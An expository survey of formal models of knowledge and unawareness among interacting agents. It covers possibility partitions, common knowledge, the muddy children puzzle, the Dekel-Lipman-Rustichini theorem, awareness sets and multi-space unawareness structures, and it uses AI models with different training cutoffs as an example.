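# Knowledge and Unawareness Among Interacting AI Agents

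## Knowledge, uncertainty and unawareness

Interactive epistemology is the formal study of what several agents know about the world and about each other. An agent is anything to which it is useful to ascribe knowledge, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. In *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ascribe knowledge even to the wires in a computer. The subject began in philosophy, with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Economists and computer scientists took it up later, for practical reasons. The seller of a car has to consider what the buyer knows about the car, and the buyer has to consider what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge. Two programs that must agree on something over a network face much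 the same problem.

Most of this work deals with missing information, where an agent can list the ways the world might be but cannot tell which is real. Since the late 1980s, a smaller literature has dealt with missing concepts, where the agent's list leaves out some possibilities.

### Lacking information and lacking the concept

A tenant who moves into a basement flat may not know whether the boiler works, but she can wonder about it, estimate the odds and ask the landlord. If she has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground, she also does not know whether the flat has radon. However, she does not estimate the odds or ask about it, so she learns nothing about radon even if the landlord honestly answers every question she thinks of.

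*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the formal work, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a shorter introduction, compares it with risk and ambiguity, a distinction economists owe to Frank Knight. Under risk, an agent can list every relevant possibility and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the agent still has the complete list but has trouble finding the probabilities. An unaware agent does not have the complete list.

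One AI system can be uncertain about something of which another is unaware simply because their training data ends at different dates. A large language model learns from text up to a knowledge cutoff, and later events reach it only if someone puts them in its instructions or it looks them up. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the cutoff of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the company's developer documentation lists June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose the two work on the same program, and a serious flaw in one of its software libraries became public in March 2026. The newer model may know of the flaw but be uncertain whether this program's copy of the library has been fixed. The older model, unless it has been told of the flaw or has looked it up, is unaware of it, so it will not check for the flaw or ask the newer model about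 it. The newer model has such gaps too. Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, reported on 27 October 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a compression library. Neither model can have learned of that report in training.

This case is less clear-cut than the tenant's for two reasons. First, the older model has the words "library", "flaw" and "attacker", and could easily write "this library has a flaw that lets an attacker in". It is merely uncertain whether that sentence is true. It has no concept of the particular flaw, so whether it counts as unaware depends on which facts one treats as basic. Second, language models can produce the name of a thing they have never encountered. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, found six models with cutoffs no later than January 2025 that wrote "2.2.5" as the version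 of the numerical library numpy. That version came out in April 2025, so the models had presumably just continued the numbering.

The other complication is that a model may not know or use information published before its cutoff. Wang and colleagues had ten models write Python code for 1,000 programming tasks and name the version of each library they used. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a known flaw. Counting each flaw once for every model that introduced it, 81.8% were public before the model's cutoff. The share was 72% for a model with a cutoff of January 2025 and 91% for one with a cutoff of January 2026. They conclude that the exposure was avoidable in principle, which is fair, although a public notice may not have been in the training text. In most of these cases, then, the date does not show that the model lacked the concept, since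 it may have had the concept and failed to use it. The dates rule out that the model learned of the flaw in training only for the remaining 18%.

### States, events and possibility sets

The standard model of knowledge starts from a set $\Omega$ of states. Each state completely describes one way the world might be, including what each agent knows. An event is a set of states that represents a fact holding in exactly those states. The event that $E$ and $F$ both hold is then the intersection $E \cap F$, the event that $E$ fails is the complement $\neg E$, and $E$ implies $F$ when $E \subseteq F$.

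At each state $\omega$, agent $i$ has a possibility set $P_i(\omega)$, which contains the states that $i$ cannot rule out given its information at $\omega$. If an agent has the same information in two states, it cannot tell them apart, and its possibility set is the same in both. An agent's possibility sets therefore never partly overlap. They form a partition of $\Omega$, meaning that they divide it into separate cells. Economists mostly take this framework from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976).

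An agent knows an event if the event holds in every state that the agent cannot rule out:

$$K_i(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P_i(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

Since $K_i(E)$ is a set of states, it is itself an event, so other agents can know it or fail to know it. The theory of what agents know about each other depends on this property. For example, $K_j(K_i(E))$ is the event that $j$ knows that $i$ knows $E$.

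*A Model for Knowledge*, the next chapter of the same textbook (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), works through an example with three states and the weather in San Francisco. In a story version of the example, Bob lives in San Francisco and can see the sky, while Ann is abroad. A friend sometimes texts Ann when it is sunny in San Francisco, but never when it rains. Bob does not see the texts.

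| State | Weather | Text to Ann | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | sun | no | $s$, $t$ | $s$, $u$ |
| $t$ | rain | no | $s$, $t$ | $t$ |
| $u$ | sun | yes | $u$ | $s$, $u$ |

Let $E$ be the event that it is sunny, so $E = \{s, u\}$. Ann knows $E$ only when she has received the text: $K_A(E) = \{u\}$. Bob knows $E$ whenever it is true: $K_B(E) = \{s, u\}$. Suppose the real state is $s$. Ann does not know that it is sunny, but in both states she considers possible, Bob knows the weather. So she knows that Bob knows whether it is sunny, and could ask him. Bob does not know that Ann doesn't know it is sunny, because he cannot rule out $u$, where she has received the text. The weather is the same in $s$ and $u$, but they are different states because Ann's information differs.

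Three properties of knowledge follow from the partition.

- Truth: $K_i(E) \subseteq E$. If an agent knows something, it is so.
- Positive introspection: $K_i(E) \subseteq K_i(K_i(E))$. If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows.
- Negative introspection: $\neg K_i(E) \subseteq K_i(\neg K_i(E))$. If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know.

Truth holds because the real state is always among those the agent cannot rule out. The other two hold because the possibility set is the same throughout a cell, so the agent knows $E$ either everywhere in the cell or nowhere in it. $K_i(E)$ and its complement are therefore both collections of whole cells, and an agent always knows any event that contains the whole cell it is in. In the story, Ann does not know $E$ at $s$ or at $t$. Those two states make up one of her cells, so whenever she does not know that it is sunny,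 she knows that she does not know.

Philosophers usually take truth to separate knowledge from belief, which can be false. Another consequence is that if $E \subseteq F$, an agent who knows $E$ also knows $F$, however hard it would be to work out that $E$ implies $F$. The agents are therefore logically omniscient. Fagin and colleagues defend this by reading "the agent knows $E$" as "$E$ follows from the agent's information", which an outside observer can assert without supposing that the agent has done any reasoning.

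Negative introspection is harder to defend for the tenant. She does not know that there is radon in the flat, and she does not know that she does not know it, since the question has never crossed her mind. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that dropping negative introspection while keeping the rest of the model is not enough to represent her unawareness.

### Mutual and common knowledge

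An event is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. In symbols, $M(E)$ is the intersection of $K_i(E)$ over all agents $i$. This says nothing about what the members know of each other. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, and each thinks that nobody else has heard. If one of them says it out loud, then everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. That is common knowledge:

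$$C(E) = M(E) \cap M(M(E)) \cap M(M(M(E))) \cap \dots$$

In the weather story, $M(E) = \{u\}$, because Ann and Bob both know that it is sunny only when the text has come. But at $u$ Bob cannot rule out $s$, where Ann has had no text, so he does not know that Ann knows. So $M(M(E))$ is empty, and the sunshine is never common knowledge.

Aumann gave a test for common knowledge that avoids checking infinitely many levels one by one. A state is reachable if we can get to it from the real state by repeatedly moving to a state that some agent cannot rule out. An event is common knowledge exactly if it holds in every reachable state. At $u$, Bob cannot rule out $s$, and at $s$, Ann cannot rule out $t$, where it rains. All three states are reachable from each other, so an event is common knowledge between Ann and Bob only if it holds in all three. One such event is that Bob knows the weather.

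The construction assumes that the agents know each other's partitions: Ann knows what Bob can and cannot tell apart, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a complete description of a state includes how information reaches each agent. His argument is reasonable as long as every agent can describe every state, but it becomes doubtful when some states involve things that one of the agents has never thought of.

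### The muddy children

Common knowledge can matter in practice, as an old puzzle shows. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of it in 1953. Alice and Bob have been playing outside and both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and they answer truthfully and at the same time. Both say no the first time and yes the second time.

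The father has told the children something each could already see, but without his remark they would keep saying no forever. To see why, we can label the four states MM, MC, CM and CC, with M for muddy, C for clean and Alice's forehead first. At MM, Alice cannot rule out CM, and Bob cannot rule out MC. Let $E$ be the event that at least one child is muddy, which holds everywhere except at CC. Alice knows $E$ when she sees mud on Bob, at MM and CM, and Bob knows it at MM and MC. At MM both know $E$, so it is mutual knowledge. But Alice does not know that Bob knows $E$, because the state might be CM, where Bob sees that his sister is clean and cannot rule out CC.

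The announcement rules out CC for both children, and each knows that the other has ruled it out too. If Alice alone were muddy, she would now see Bob's clean forehead and know that the mud was hers, and the same goes for Bob. So when both say no, they rule out MC and CM, which leaves only MM, and both then say yes. Without the announcement, the first "no" would carry no information, because with CC not ruled out, each child would say no in all four states.

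If Charlie, also muddy, joins them, the eight possible states form the corners of a cube. Each edge joins two states that differ only in whether one child is muddy, and that child cannot tell them apart. Before the father speaks, everyone knows that someone is muddy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, since Alice, for example, can see that Bob sees Charlie. But three steps along the edges lead from the state where all are muddy to the state where none is, so the third level of "everyone knows" fails. The father's announcement removes the state where none is muddy. The first round of "no" answers removes the three states with one muddy child, the second removes the three with two, and all three children answer "yes" to the third question. In general, with $k$ muddy children, $k-1$ levels of "everyone knows" hold before the father speaks, and the children need $k$.

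It matters that the father speaks in public. Fagin and colleagues consider a father who takes each child aside and says the same words in private. Each child then hears only what they already knew, and nothing becomes common knowledge. Secretly bugging each other, so that each child knows all the others have heard, does not help, because nobody knows that the others know this. The reasoning also fails if Alice thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Charlie missed the announcement. She then cannot say yes at the third question, even if Charlie heard it and Bob knows he did.

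### The owner and the buyer

The children learn by ruling out states they had already considered, whereas the tenant who hears about radon for the first time adds new states to her list. When two agents are unaware of different things, even a simple bargain becomes hard to analyse. *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2003) aims to model such cases.

A firm's shares are currently worth $100 each. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value of each share by $20, but does not know whether it will happen. A potential buyer has never thought of a lawsuit, but is aware of a possible innovation, a new use for the firm's product, that would add $20 a share. The buyer does not know whether the innovation will succeed, and the owner has never thought of it. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows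 that the owner is unaware of the innovation, but neither knows of the gap in their own awareness.

The owner therefore thinks a share is worth either $100 or $80, while the buyer thinks it is worth either $100 or $120. An outsider who is aware of both the possible lawsuit and the possible innovation, and who assumes their effects add up, sees four cases: the share is worth $100 if neither happens, $80 if only the lawsuit happens, $120 if only the innovation happens, and $100 if both happen.

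Now the buyer offers $100 a share. The buyer thinks the shares can only turn out to be worth $100 or more, while the owner thinks they can only turn out to be worth $100 or less. Ordinarily, a careful seller would ask what the buyer knows that makes the firm attractive. But this owner has never conceived of the innovation and knows that the buyer has never conceived of the lawsuit, so to the owner there seems to be nothing the buyer could know. Will the owner sell?

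## Why standard models exclude unawareness, and how awareness sets admit it

To work out whether the owner will sell, we first need a model that allows gaps in awareness. The standard model of states and possibility sets cannot represent such gaps, whatever possibility sets we choose.

### Defining awareness through knowledge

In 1994 Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed to define awareness in terms of knowledge. An agent is aware of an event $E$ if it knows $E$ or knows that it does not know $E$. Otherwise it is unaware of $E$. For a single agent we can drop the subscripts and write:

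$$A(E) = K(E) \cup K(\neg K(E))$$
$$U(E) = \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$$

The tenant does not know that the boiler works, but she knows that she does not know it, so she is aware of it. She also does not know that there is radon in the flat, and she does not know that she does not know it, so she is unaware of it. The definition fits both cases and adds nothing to the standard model.

Negative introspection is the condition $\neg K(E) \subseteq K(\neg K(E))$. If it holds, then $A(E)$ contains both $K(E)$ and $\neg K(E)$, which together make up $\Omega$, so every agent is aware of every event in every state. Conversely, if an agent is aware of $E$ in every state, then wherever it does not know $E$, it knows that it does not. Full awareness and negative introspection are therefore equivalent under this definition. Since negative introspection holds whenever the possibility sets form a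 partition, no model with partitions contains unawareness.

The obvious response is to give up the partition. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday 2024) retells John Geanakoplos's 1989 story about Watson, Sherlock Holmes's assistant. If a dog barks, Watson hears it and knows that it barked. If the dog stays quiet, the idea of a bark does not cross his mind. We can try to capture this with two states, $b$ (bark) and $q$ (quiet), and overlapping possibility sets: $P(b) = \{b\}$ and $P(q) = \{b, q\}$. In the quiet state, Watson does not reason that he would have heard a bark, so he does not rule out $b$.

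Let $B = \{b\}$ be the event that the dog barks. Then $K(B) = \{b\}$ and $\neg K(B) = \{q\}$. Watson never knows $\{q\}$, because neither possibility set lies inside it. So at $q$ he does not know $B$ and does not know that he does not know it, which makes him unaware of the bark, as intended.

But Watson never knows the event $\{q\}$, that the dog is quiet, so $\neg K(\{q\}) = \Omega$. He always knows $\Omega$, because every possibility set lies inside it. So he knows that he does not know that the dog is quiet, which makes him aware of the quiet. It is odd that he is unaware of barking but aware of its absence. And $\{q\}$ is also the event that Watson is unaware of the bark, so he is aware of his own unawareness of it, even though anyone who can think "I am unaware of the bark" can surely think of the bark.

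### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that Watson's trouble is general. They treat knowledge and unawareness as two operators on events, $K$ and $U$. They do not assume that $K$ comes from possibility sets, or that $U$ is defined from $K$. They ask only for four conditions, the first three for every event $E$:

- Plausibility: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$. An agent that is unaware of $E$ does not know $E$, and does not know that it does not know $E$. This is one direction of the 1994 definition.
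- KU introspection: $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. The tenant may suspect that there are dangers she has never heard of, but she cannot know that radon is one of them.
- AU reflection: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$. An agent that is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of $E$.
- Necessitation: $K(\Omega) = \Omega$. An agent always knows the event that holds in every state, for example that it is raining or not raining.

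From these it follows that $U(E) = \emptyset$ for every event $E$, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof is one line:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset$$

The first step follows from AU reflection. The second follows from plausibility, with $U(E)$ in place of $E$. By KU introspection, $K(U(E))$ is empty, so its complement is $\Omega$, which gives the first equality. By necessitation, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, so its complement is empty.

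In words, suppose the tenant is unaware of radon. Then she is also unaware of her own unawareness of radon. She can never know that she is unaware of radon, so the event "she does not know that she is unaware of radon" holds in every state. It is therefore the same event as "rain or no rain", which she knows. So she knows that she does not know that she is unaware of radon. But plausibility rules out such knowledge about anything she is unaware of, including her own unawareness of radon. This contradicts the supposition, so she must be aware of radon.

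As Schipper points out, every notion of knowledge or belief in the literature satisfies necessitation, including assigning an event a probability of at least $p$. To address the objection that real reasoners do not know every tautology, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also have a version that replaces necessitation with the assumption that if $E \subseteq F$, an agent who knows $E$ knows $F$. The other three conditions still give $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(\Omega)$. Since every event is a subset of $\Omega$, an agent who does not know $\Omega$ knows nothing, so a tenant who had never heard of radon would not know even her own address.

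### Which assumption to give up

Watson's two-state model satisfies every condition except AU reflection. Few people want to give up AU reflection, although Fukuda (2021) studied such models. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006) and Li (2009) instead gave up KU introspection in the form above. Their models have several state spaces. In them, the event that an agent knows it is unaware of $E$ contains no states but is still tied to the vocabulary of $E$, so it differs from the empty event. Fritz and Lederman (2015) kept a single state space but required plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection only in a selected set of states.

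*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) defends an ordinary possible-worlds model, in which the content of a thought is a set of worlds. The defence depends on whether $K$ stands for belief or for knowledge. If it stands for belief, Elliott drops KU introspection, because people can be wrong about their own minds. Elliott imagines that philosophers have persuaded a man named Iggy that neither beliefs nor awareness of propositions exist. Iggy has thought hard about the proposition that he does not believe in folk psychology, so he is aware of it, yet he believes that he is unaware of it. Without KU introspection the proof fails. Elliott confirms this with a three-world model that satisfies the other conditions, in which an agent can tell one world from the other two but cannot tell those two apart.

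Nobody can know a falsehood, so this option is unavailable when $K$ stands for knowledge. Elliott and Holliday both instead reject the part of plausibility that says $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(E))$. They argue that an event is only a set of states and has no parts. The event that the tenant does not know that she is unaware of radon is $\Omega$, and so is the event that it is raining or not raining. She can therefore know $\Omega$ by knowing that it is raining or not raining, without ever having thought about radon. Holliday compares assuming otherwise to thinking that a student who is aware of a number must be aware of every number from which one could calculate it.

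Holliday also argues against plausibility without using KU introspection. Let $F$ be the event that the flat has radon and the tenant is aware of radon in the flat but does not know that it is there. She cannot know $F$. If she did, $F$ would be true, so she would be aware of radon, and since $F$ implies that the flat has radon, she would know that too. But then $F$ would be false. So $\neg K(F)$ is $\Omega$. She knows $\Omega$, so by plausibility she can never be unaware of $F$. Yet a tenant who has never heard of radon is unaware of $F$. The argument adapts a puzzle about unknowable facts that Frederic Fitch published in 1963, and it counts directly against the condition that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini thought the most plausible.

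Under Holliday's small change, an agent that is unaware of $E$ still does not know $E$, but the condition $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(E))$ applies only when $\neg K(E)$ is not the whole of $\Omega$. Unawareness then becomes possible, and the model describes Watson more accurately. Holliday's model has a coarse possibility that leaves open whether the dog barks, and two finer ones that specify whether it does. When the dog is quiet, Watson is aware only of the coarse possibility, so he is unaware of both the bark and its absence.

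These replies imply that anyone who knows that it is raining or not raining also counts as knowing every other event that holds in all states, however exotic the words for it. Elliott accepts this, and argues that it is not specific to unawareness, because possible-worlds models have always had trouble distinguishing sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. That seems right, but the problem is more serious for unawareness. Elliott imagines an alien who says, in its own language, that Iggy is unaware that skirnobs, a local fruit, are poisonous. Iggy can think "what the alien just said is true" without understanding it, and he can think of skirnobs as "the fruit the alien just mentioned". If that is enough for awareness, hardly anyone is unaware of anything. Elliott avoids this result by counting two thoughts as the same only if one can tell by reasoning alone that they are equivalent.

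Holliday's other objection, from December 2024, is to the 1994 definition. An investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding this by fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it is not. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he believes he has it. Under the definition, he is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may have spent weeks checking it. He may instead be unaware of the kind of fraud.

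The investor is a counterexample to the converse of plausibility, $\neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E)) \subseteq U(E)$. The theorem still holds because its proof does not use the converse. But the example shows that we can infer unawareness from missing knowledge only if the agents make no mistakes about what they know.

### Awareness sets

In 1988, ten years before the theorem appeared, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a model to which it does not apply. They wanted to avoid logical omniscience, and they started from Hector Levesque's distinction between implicit and explicit belief. They kept the states and possibility sets, and attached to each state an awareness set $\mathcal{A}_i(\omega)$, a list of the sentences that agent $i$ can think about there.

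This requires a language as well as events. Its simplest sentences are basic propositions, such as "the lawsuit happens". From these we build longer sentences with "not" and "and", and with three operators for each agent: $L_i$ for implicit knowledge, $A_i$ for awareness and $K_i$, from here on, for explicit knowledge. The model lists which basic propositions are true in each state. The truth of every other sentence at a state $\omega$ follows from these clauses:

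- $\neg\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is not.
- $\varphi \land \psi$ is true if both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are.
- $L_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true in every state in $P_i(\omega)$.
- $A_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is in $\mathcal{A}_i(\omega)$.
- $K_i\varphi$ is true if both $L_i\varphi$ and $A_i\varphi$ are.

Implicit knowledge is thus the knowledge of the standard model, and explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge of something the agent is aware of.

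The awareness set can be any list of sentences. Elliott finds four notions of awareness in the 1988 paper: being able to entertain a thought, attending to it, having taken it into account, and being able to derive it in a given time. Schipper suggests that an awareness set could contain $\varphi \land \psi$ but not $\psi \land \varphi$, to represent someone who reads only the top of a list of search results. When awareness sets are used to model missing concepts, two restrictions are usual. The first is that basic propositions generate awareness, which means that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly if it is aware of every basic proposition in it. The awareness set then amounts to a vocabulary. The second is that agents know what they are aware of, which means that an agent's awareness set is the same throughout its possibility set.

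With these restrictions and with partitions, the main axioms for explicit knowledge are as follows.

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Knowledge implies awareness | $K_i\varphi \to A_i\varphi$ |
| Symmetry | $A_i\neg\varphi \leftrightarrow A_i\varphi$ |
| Conjunction | $A_i(\varphi \land \psi) \leftrightarrow A_i\varphi \land A_i\psi$ |
| Reflection on knowledge | $A_i\varphi \leftrightarrow A_iK_i\varphi$ |
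| Reflection on awareness | $A_i\varphi \leftrightarrow A_iA_i\varphi$ |
| Awareness introspection | $A_i\varphi \to K_iA_i\varphi$ |
| Distribution | $K_i\varphi \land K_i(\varphi \to \psi) \to K_i\psi$ |
| Truth | $K_i\varphi \to \varphi$ |
| Positive introspection | $K_i\varphi \to K_iK_i\varphi$ |
| Weak negative introspection | $\neg K_i\varphi \land A_i\varphi \to K_i\neg K_i\varphi$ |

There is also a rule that if $\varphi$ is provable, an agent aware of $\varphi$ knows it. Halpern, and later Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, proved that these principles and ordinary propositional logic together yield exactly the sentences true in every state of every such model.

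Weak negative introspection fits the tenant's case. She knows that she does not know whether the boiler works, but the axiom does not apply to radon because she lacks the concept. She still reasons perfectly within her vocabulary, so bad logic does not explain what she fails to know for lack of a concept.

Halpern also proved that in these models an agent is aware of $\varphi$ if and only if it knows $\varphi$ or knows that it does not know $\varphi$. So Modica and Rustichini's definition is correct for agents whose possibility sets form a partition. It can fail for other agents, such as the overconfident investor, who does not know that he does not know.

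The restriction to basic propositions is a convenient but strong assumption. Schipper asks whether someone who can think of each proposition separately can always combine them in one complex thought. Elliott objects that, under the restriction, the owner needs only the concept of the lawsuit to be aware that the buyer is aware of it. In reality the owner would also need the concepts of the buyer and of awareness. An animal, for example, may have beliefs without any concept of belief. The restriction is a substantial idealisation in a model of interacting agents, because it lets every agent automatically think about every other agent's mind.

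### The owner and the buyer, modelled

Let $\ell$ stand for "the lawsuit happens" and $n$ for "the innovation succeeds". There are four states, one for each combination of true and false. Neither the owner nor the buyer can rule out any of them, so each possibility set is the whole of $\Omega$. In every state, the owner's awareness set contains all the sentences whose only basic proposition is $\ell$, and the buyer's contains all those whose only basic proposition is $n$. The owner's knowledge then looks like this:

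| Sentence | Implicitly known | Aware | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuit happens | no | yes | no |
| The owner does not know that the lawsuit happens | yes | yes | yes |
| The buyer is unaware of the lawsuit | yes | yes | yes |
| The owner is unaware of the innovation | yes | no | no |
| The lawsuit happens or it does not | yes | yes | yes |
| The innovation succeeds or it does not | yes | no | no |

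The owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, because this is true in all four states and the sentence mentions only $\ell$. The owner is also unaware of the innovation in all four states, but the sentence expressing this contains $n$, so the owner cannot think it. The buyer's table is the same with the lawsuit and the innovation exchanged.

The last two rows show why the theorem does not apply to this model. Both sentences are true in every state, so they express the same event, $\Omega$, but the owner is aware of only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini had identified the assumption that rules this out. Under this assumption, which they call event-sufficiency, if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, then an agent knows both or neither, and is unaware of both or neither. Any model in which knowledge and awareness apply to events satisfies event-sufficiency.

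The proof fails for the owner because necessitation holds only for sentences in the agent's own vocabulary. Plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection all hold for the owner when restated for sentences. It is also true in every state that the owner does not know that the owner is unaware of the innovation. In a model of events, this would be the event $\Omega$, and the owner would know it. Here it is a sentence about the innovation, so the owner does not explicitly know it, and the equality $\neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$ has no counterpart.

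### What is implicit knowledge?

Schipper finds implicit knowledge very hard to interpret when unawareness means lacking a concept. It is as if Isaac Newton had said that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Schipper rejects the reading that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it became aware of the matter, because becoming aware changes the agent's state of mind. For example, the owner implicitly knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation, but after becoming aware of it, the owner would not know this because it would no longer be true. Halpern's axioms omit the operator $L_i$, but the problem remains because the possibility sets in the model still represent implicit knowledge.

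Elliott distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of implicit belief. In the broad sense, an agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its beliefs, while in the narrow sense it implicitly believes only the consequences it has the concepts to entertain. Suppose Iggy's mental map of Australia has symbols for the coastline and for Sydney but none for kangaroos. The map implies that either Sydney is on the southeast coast or there are kangaroos on the Cape York Peninsula. Iggy cannot use this information, and it would be unfair to criticise him for failing to act on it, though we could fairly criticise him for missing a consequence he had the concepts to draw. On this view, broad implicit belief describes the agent's information, and only narrow implicit belief bears on its rationality.

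Lorini and Song, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, give implicit belief a concrete meaning for software. Each agent has a belief base, which is a stored set of sentences. It explicitly believes what is in the base, and implicitly believes what follows from the base together with the background information that the agents share. It is aware of the basic propositions that occur in the base. Suppose a trading program has stored "the lawsuit happens" and "if the lawsuit happens, the price falls". It implicitly believes that the price falls, and is aware of that proposition, but does not explicitly believe it until it stores the conclusion. So explicit belief is no longer implicit belief plus awareness. An advantage of this approach is that a programmer can inspect the base. Its drawback is that an agent cannot be aware of a proposition unless some stored sentence mentions it,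 even if that sentence is only a tautology.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, also deny that implicit knowledge plus awareness is enough for explicit knowledge. In their example, two students sit a geometry exam with the question "Is angle $x$ 30 degrees?" The proof uses an intermediate result, that two other angles add up to 60 degrees. One student is aware of everything in the proof. The other is unaware of the intermediate result and of the theorem about exterior angles that yields it. Both students implicitly know all the geometry, so they implicitly know that $x$ is 30 degrees, and the question makes them aware of that proposition. In Fagin and Halpern's model, both therefore explicitly know the answer. But the student who is unaware of the intermediate result has no way to reach the answer.

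Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to let unawareness make different states look the same to an agent. Two states look the same if the agent has the same awareness set in both and every basic proposition in that set has the same truth value in both. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true in every state reachable from the real one through a series of steps. Each step leads either to a state that the agent's information does not rule out or to one that looks the same. This resembles Aumann's test for common knowledge, except that all the steps concern one agent.

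Modeling the exam requires three states. In the real state $w$, the two angles add up to 60 degrees and $x$ is 30 degrees. In $v$, the angles do not add up to 60 degrees, but $x$ is 30 degrees. In $u$, the angles do not add up to 60 degrees and $x$ is not 30 degrees. Given their information, both students can tell $w$ from $v$ and $u$, but not $v$ from $u$. To the student who is unaware of the intermediate result, $w$ and $v$ look the same. She can reach $v$ from $w$, and then $u$ from $v$. Since $x$ is not 30 degrees in $u$, she does not explicitly know the answer. From $w$ her classmate can reach only $w$, and so explicitly knows the answer. For an agent that is aware of every basic proposition, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide again.

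This gives the right result for the exam, but the result depends on which states the modeller includes. Without $v$ and $u$, both of which the student's information rules out at $w$, she would know the answer in the model. The proposal also does not cover other limits on reasoning. Kubono and Tojo exclude the chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate, because that player lacks time or computing power rather than a concept.

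### An outsider's model

Schipper also complains that the agents in an awareness structure could not use it themselves. Showing the buyer the four states above would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit. To draw the situation as the buyer sees it, we would have to erase every sentence that contains $\ell$, which leaves two states, one where the innovation succeeds and one where it fails.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. An outsider's model may be enough for an engineer who wants to check what two programs can know about each other, since the engineer is an outsider. But the owner has to predict what the buyer will do, and the buyer will act on the two-state picture. The owner's picture also has two states, but they differ from the buyer's.

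## Models with several state spaces

Neither the owner nor the buyer could draw the four states of the awareness-set model, because each lacks one of the two concepts. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) proposed a model that contains both of their pictures as well as the outsider's. This model, known in later work as an unawareness structure, has several sets of states, or state spaces, one for each vocabulary. Each agent reasons within one of these spaces.

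### Spaces, projections and events

As before, let $\ell$ stand for "the lawsuit happens" and $n$ for "the innovation succeeds". A bar marks something that does not happen. The owner and the buyer need four spaces:

- $S_{\ell n}$ contains the states $\ell n$, $\ell\bar{n}$, $\bar{\ell}n$ and $\bar{\ell}\bar{n}$.
- $S_\ell$ contains the states $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$.
- $S_n$ contains the states $n$ and $\bar{n}$.
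- $S_\emptyset$ contains a single state, $*$, which describes neither the lawsuit nor the innovation.

The spaces have no states in common. The state $\ell$ is a complete description of the world for someone who has never thought of the innovation, not shorthand for the pair $\ell n$ and $\ell\bar{n}$.

We write $S' \succeq S$ if the vocabulary of $S'$ includes that of $S$. So $S_{\ell n}$ is richer than $S_\ell$ and $S_n$, and both are richer than $S_\emptyset$, but neither $S_\ell$ nor $S_n$ is richer than the other. Whenever $S' \succeq S$, a projection takes each state $\omega$ of $S'$ to a state $\omega_S$ of $S$ by erasing what the vocabulary of $S$ cannot express. The state $\ell n$ projects to $\ell$ in $S_\ell$, to $n$ in $S_n$ and to $*$ in $S_\emptyset$. Every state in $S$ must be the projection of some state in $S'$, and projecting in two steps must give the same result as projecting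 in one.

To build an event, we start with a set $D$ of states in one space $S$ and add every state in a richer space that projects into $D$:

$$D^\uparrow = \{\omega \in S' : S' \succeq S \text{ and } \omega_S \in D\}$$

The space $S$ is the base-space of the event $E$, written $S(E)$, and is the poorest space that can express $E$. The event that the lawsuit happens is $[\ell] = \{\ell, \ell n, \ell\bar{n}\}$, with base-space $S_\ell$. The set $\{\ell\}$ alone is not an event, because it leaves out the more detailed states in which the lawsuit also happens.

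Negation takes the complement within the base-space and then extends it upward: $\neg D^\uparrow = (S \setminus D)^\uparrow$. So $\neg[\ell]$ is $\{\bar{\ell}, \bar{\ell}n, \bar{\ell}\bar{n}\}$. The three remaining states, $n$, $\bar{n}$ and $*$, are in neither $[\ell]$ nor $\neg[\ell]$, because their spaces cannot express whether the lawsuit happens. *Awareness Logic* (2020) points out that an event and its negation still divide up every space rich enough to express them.

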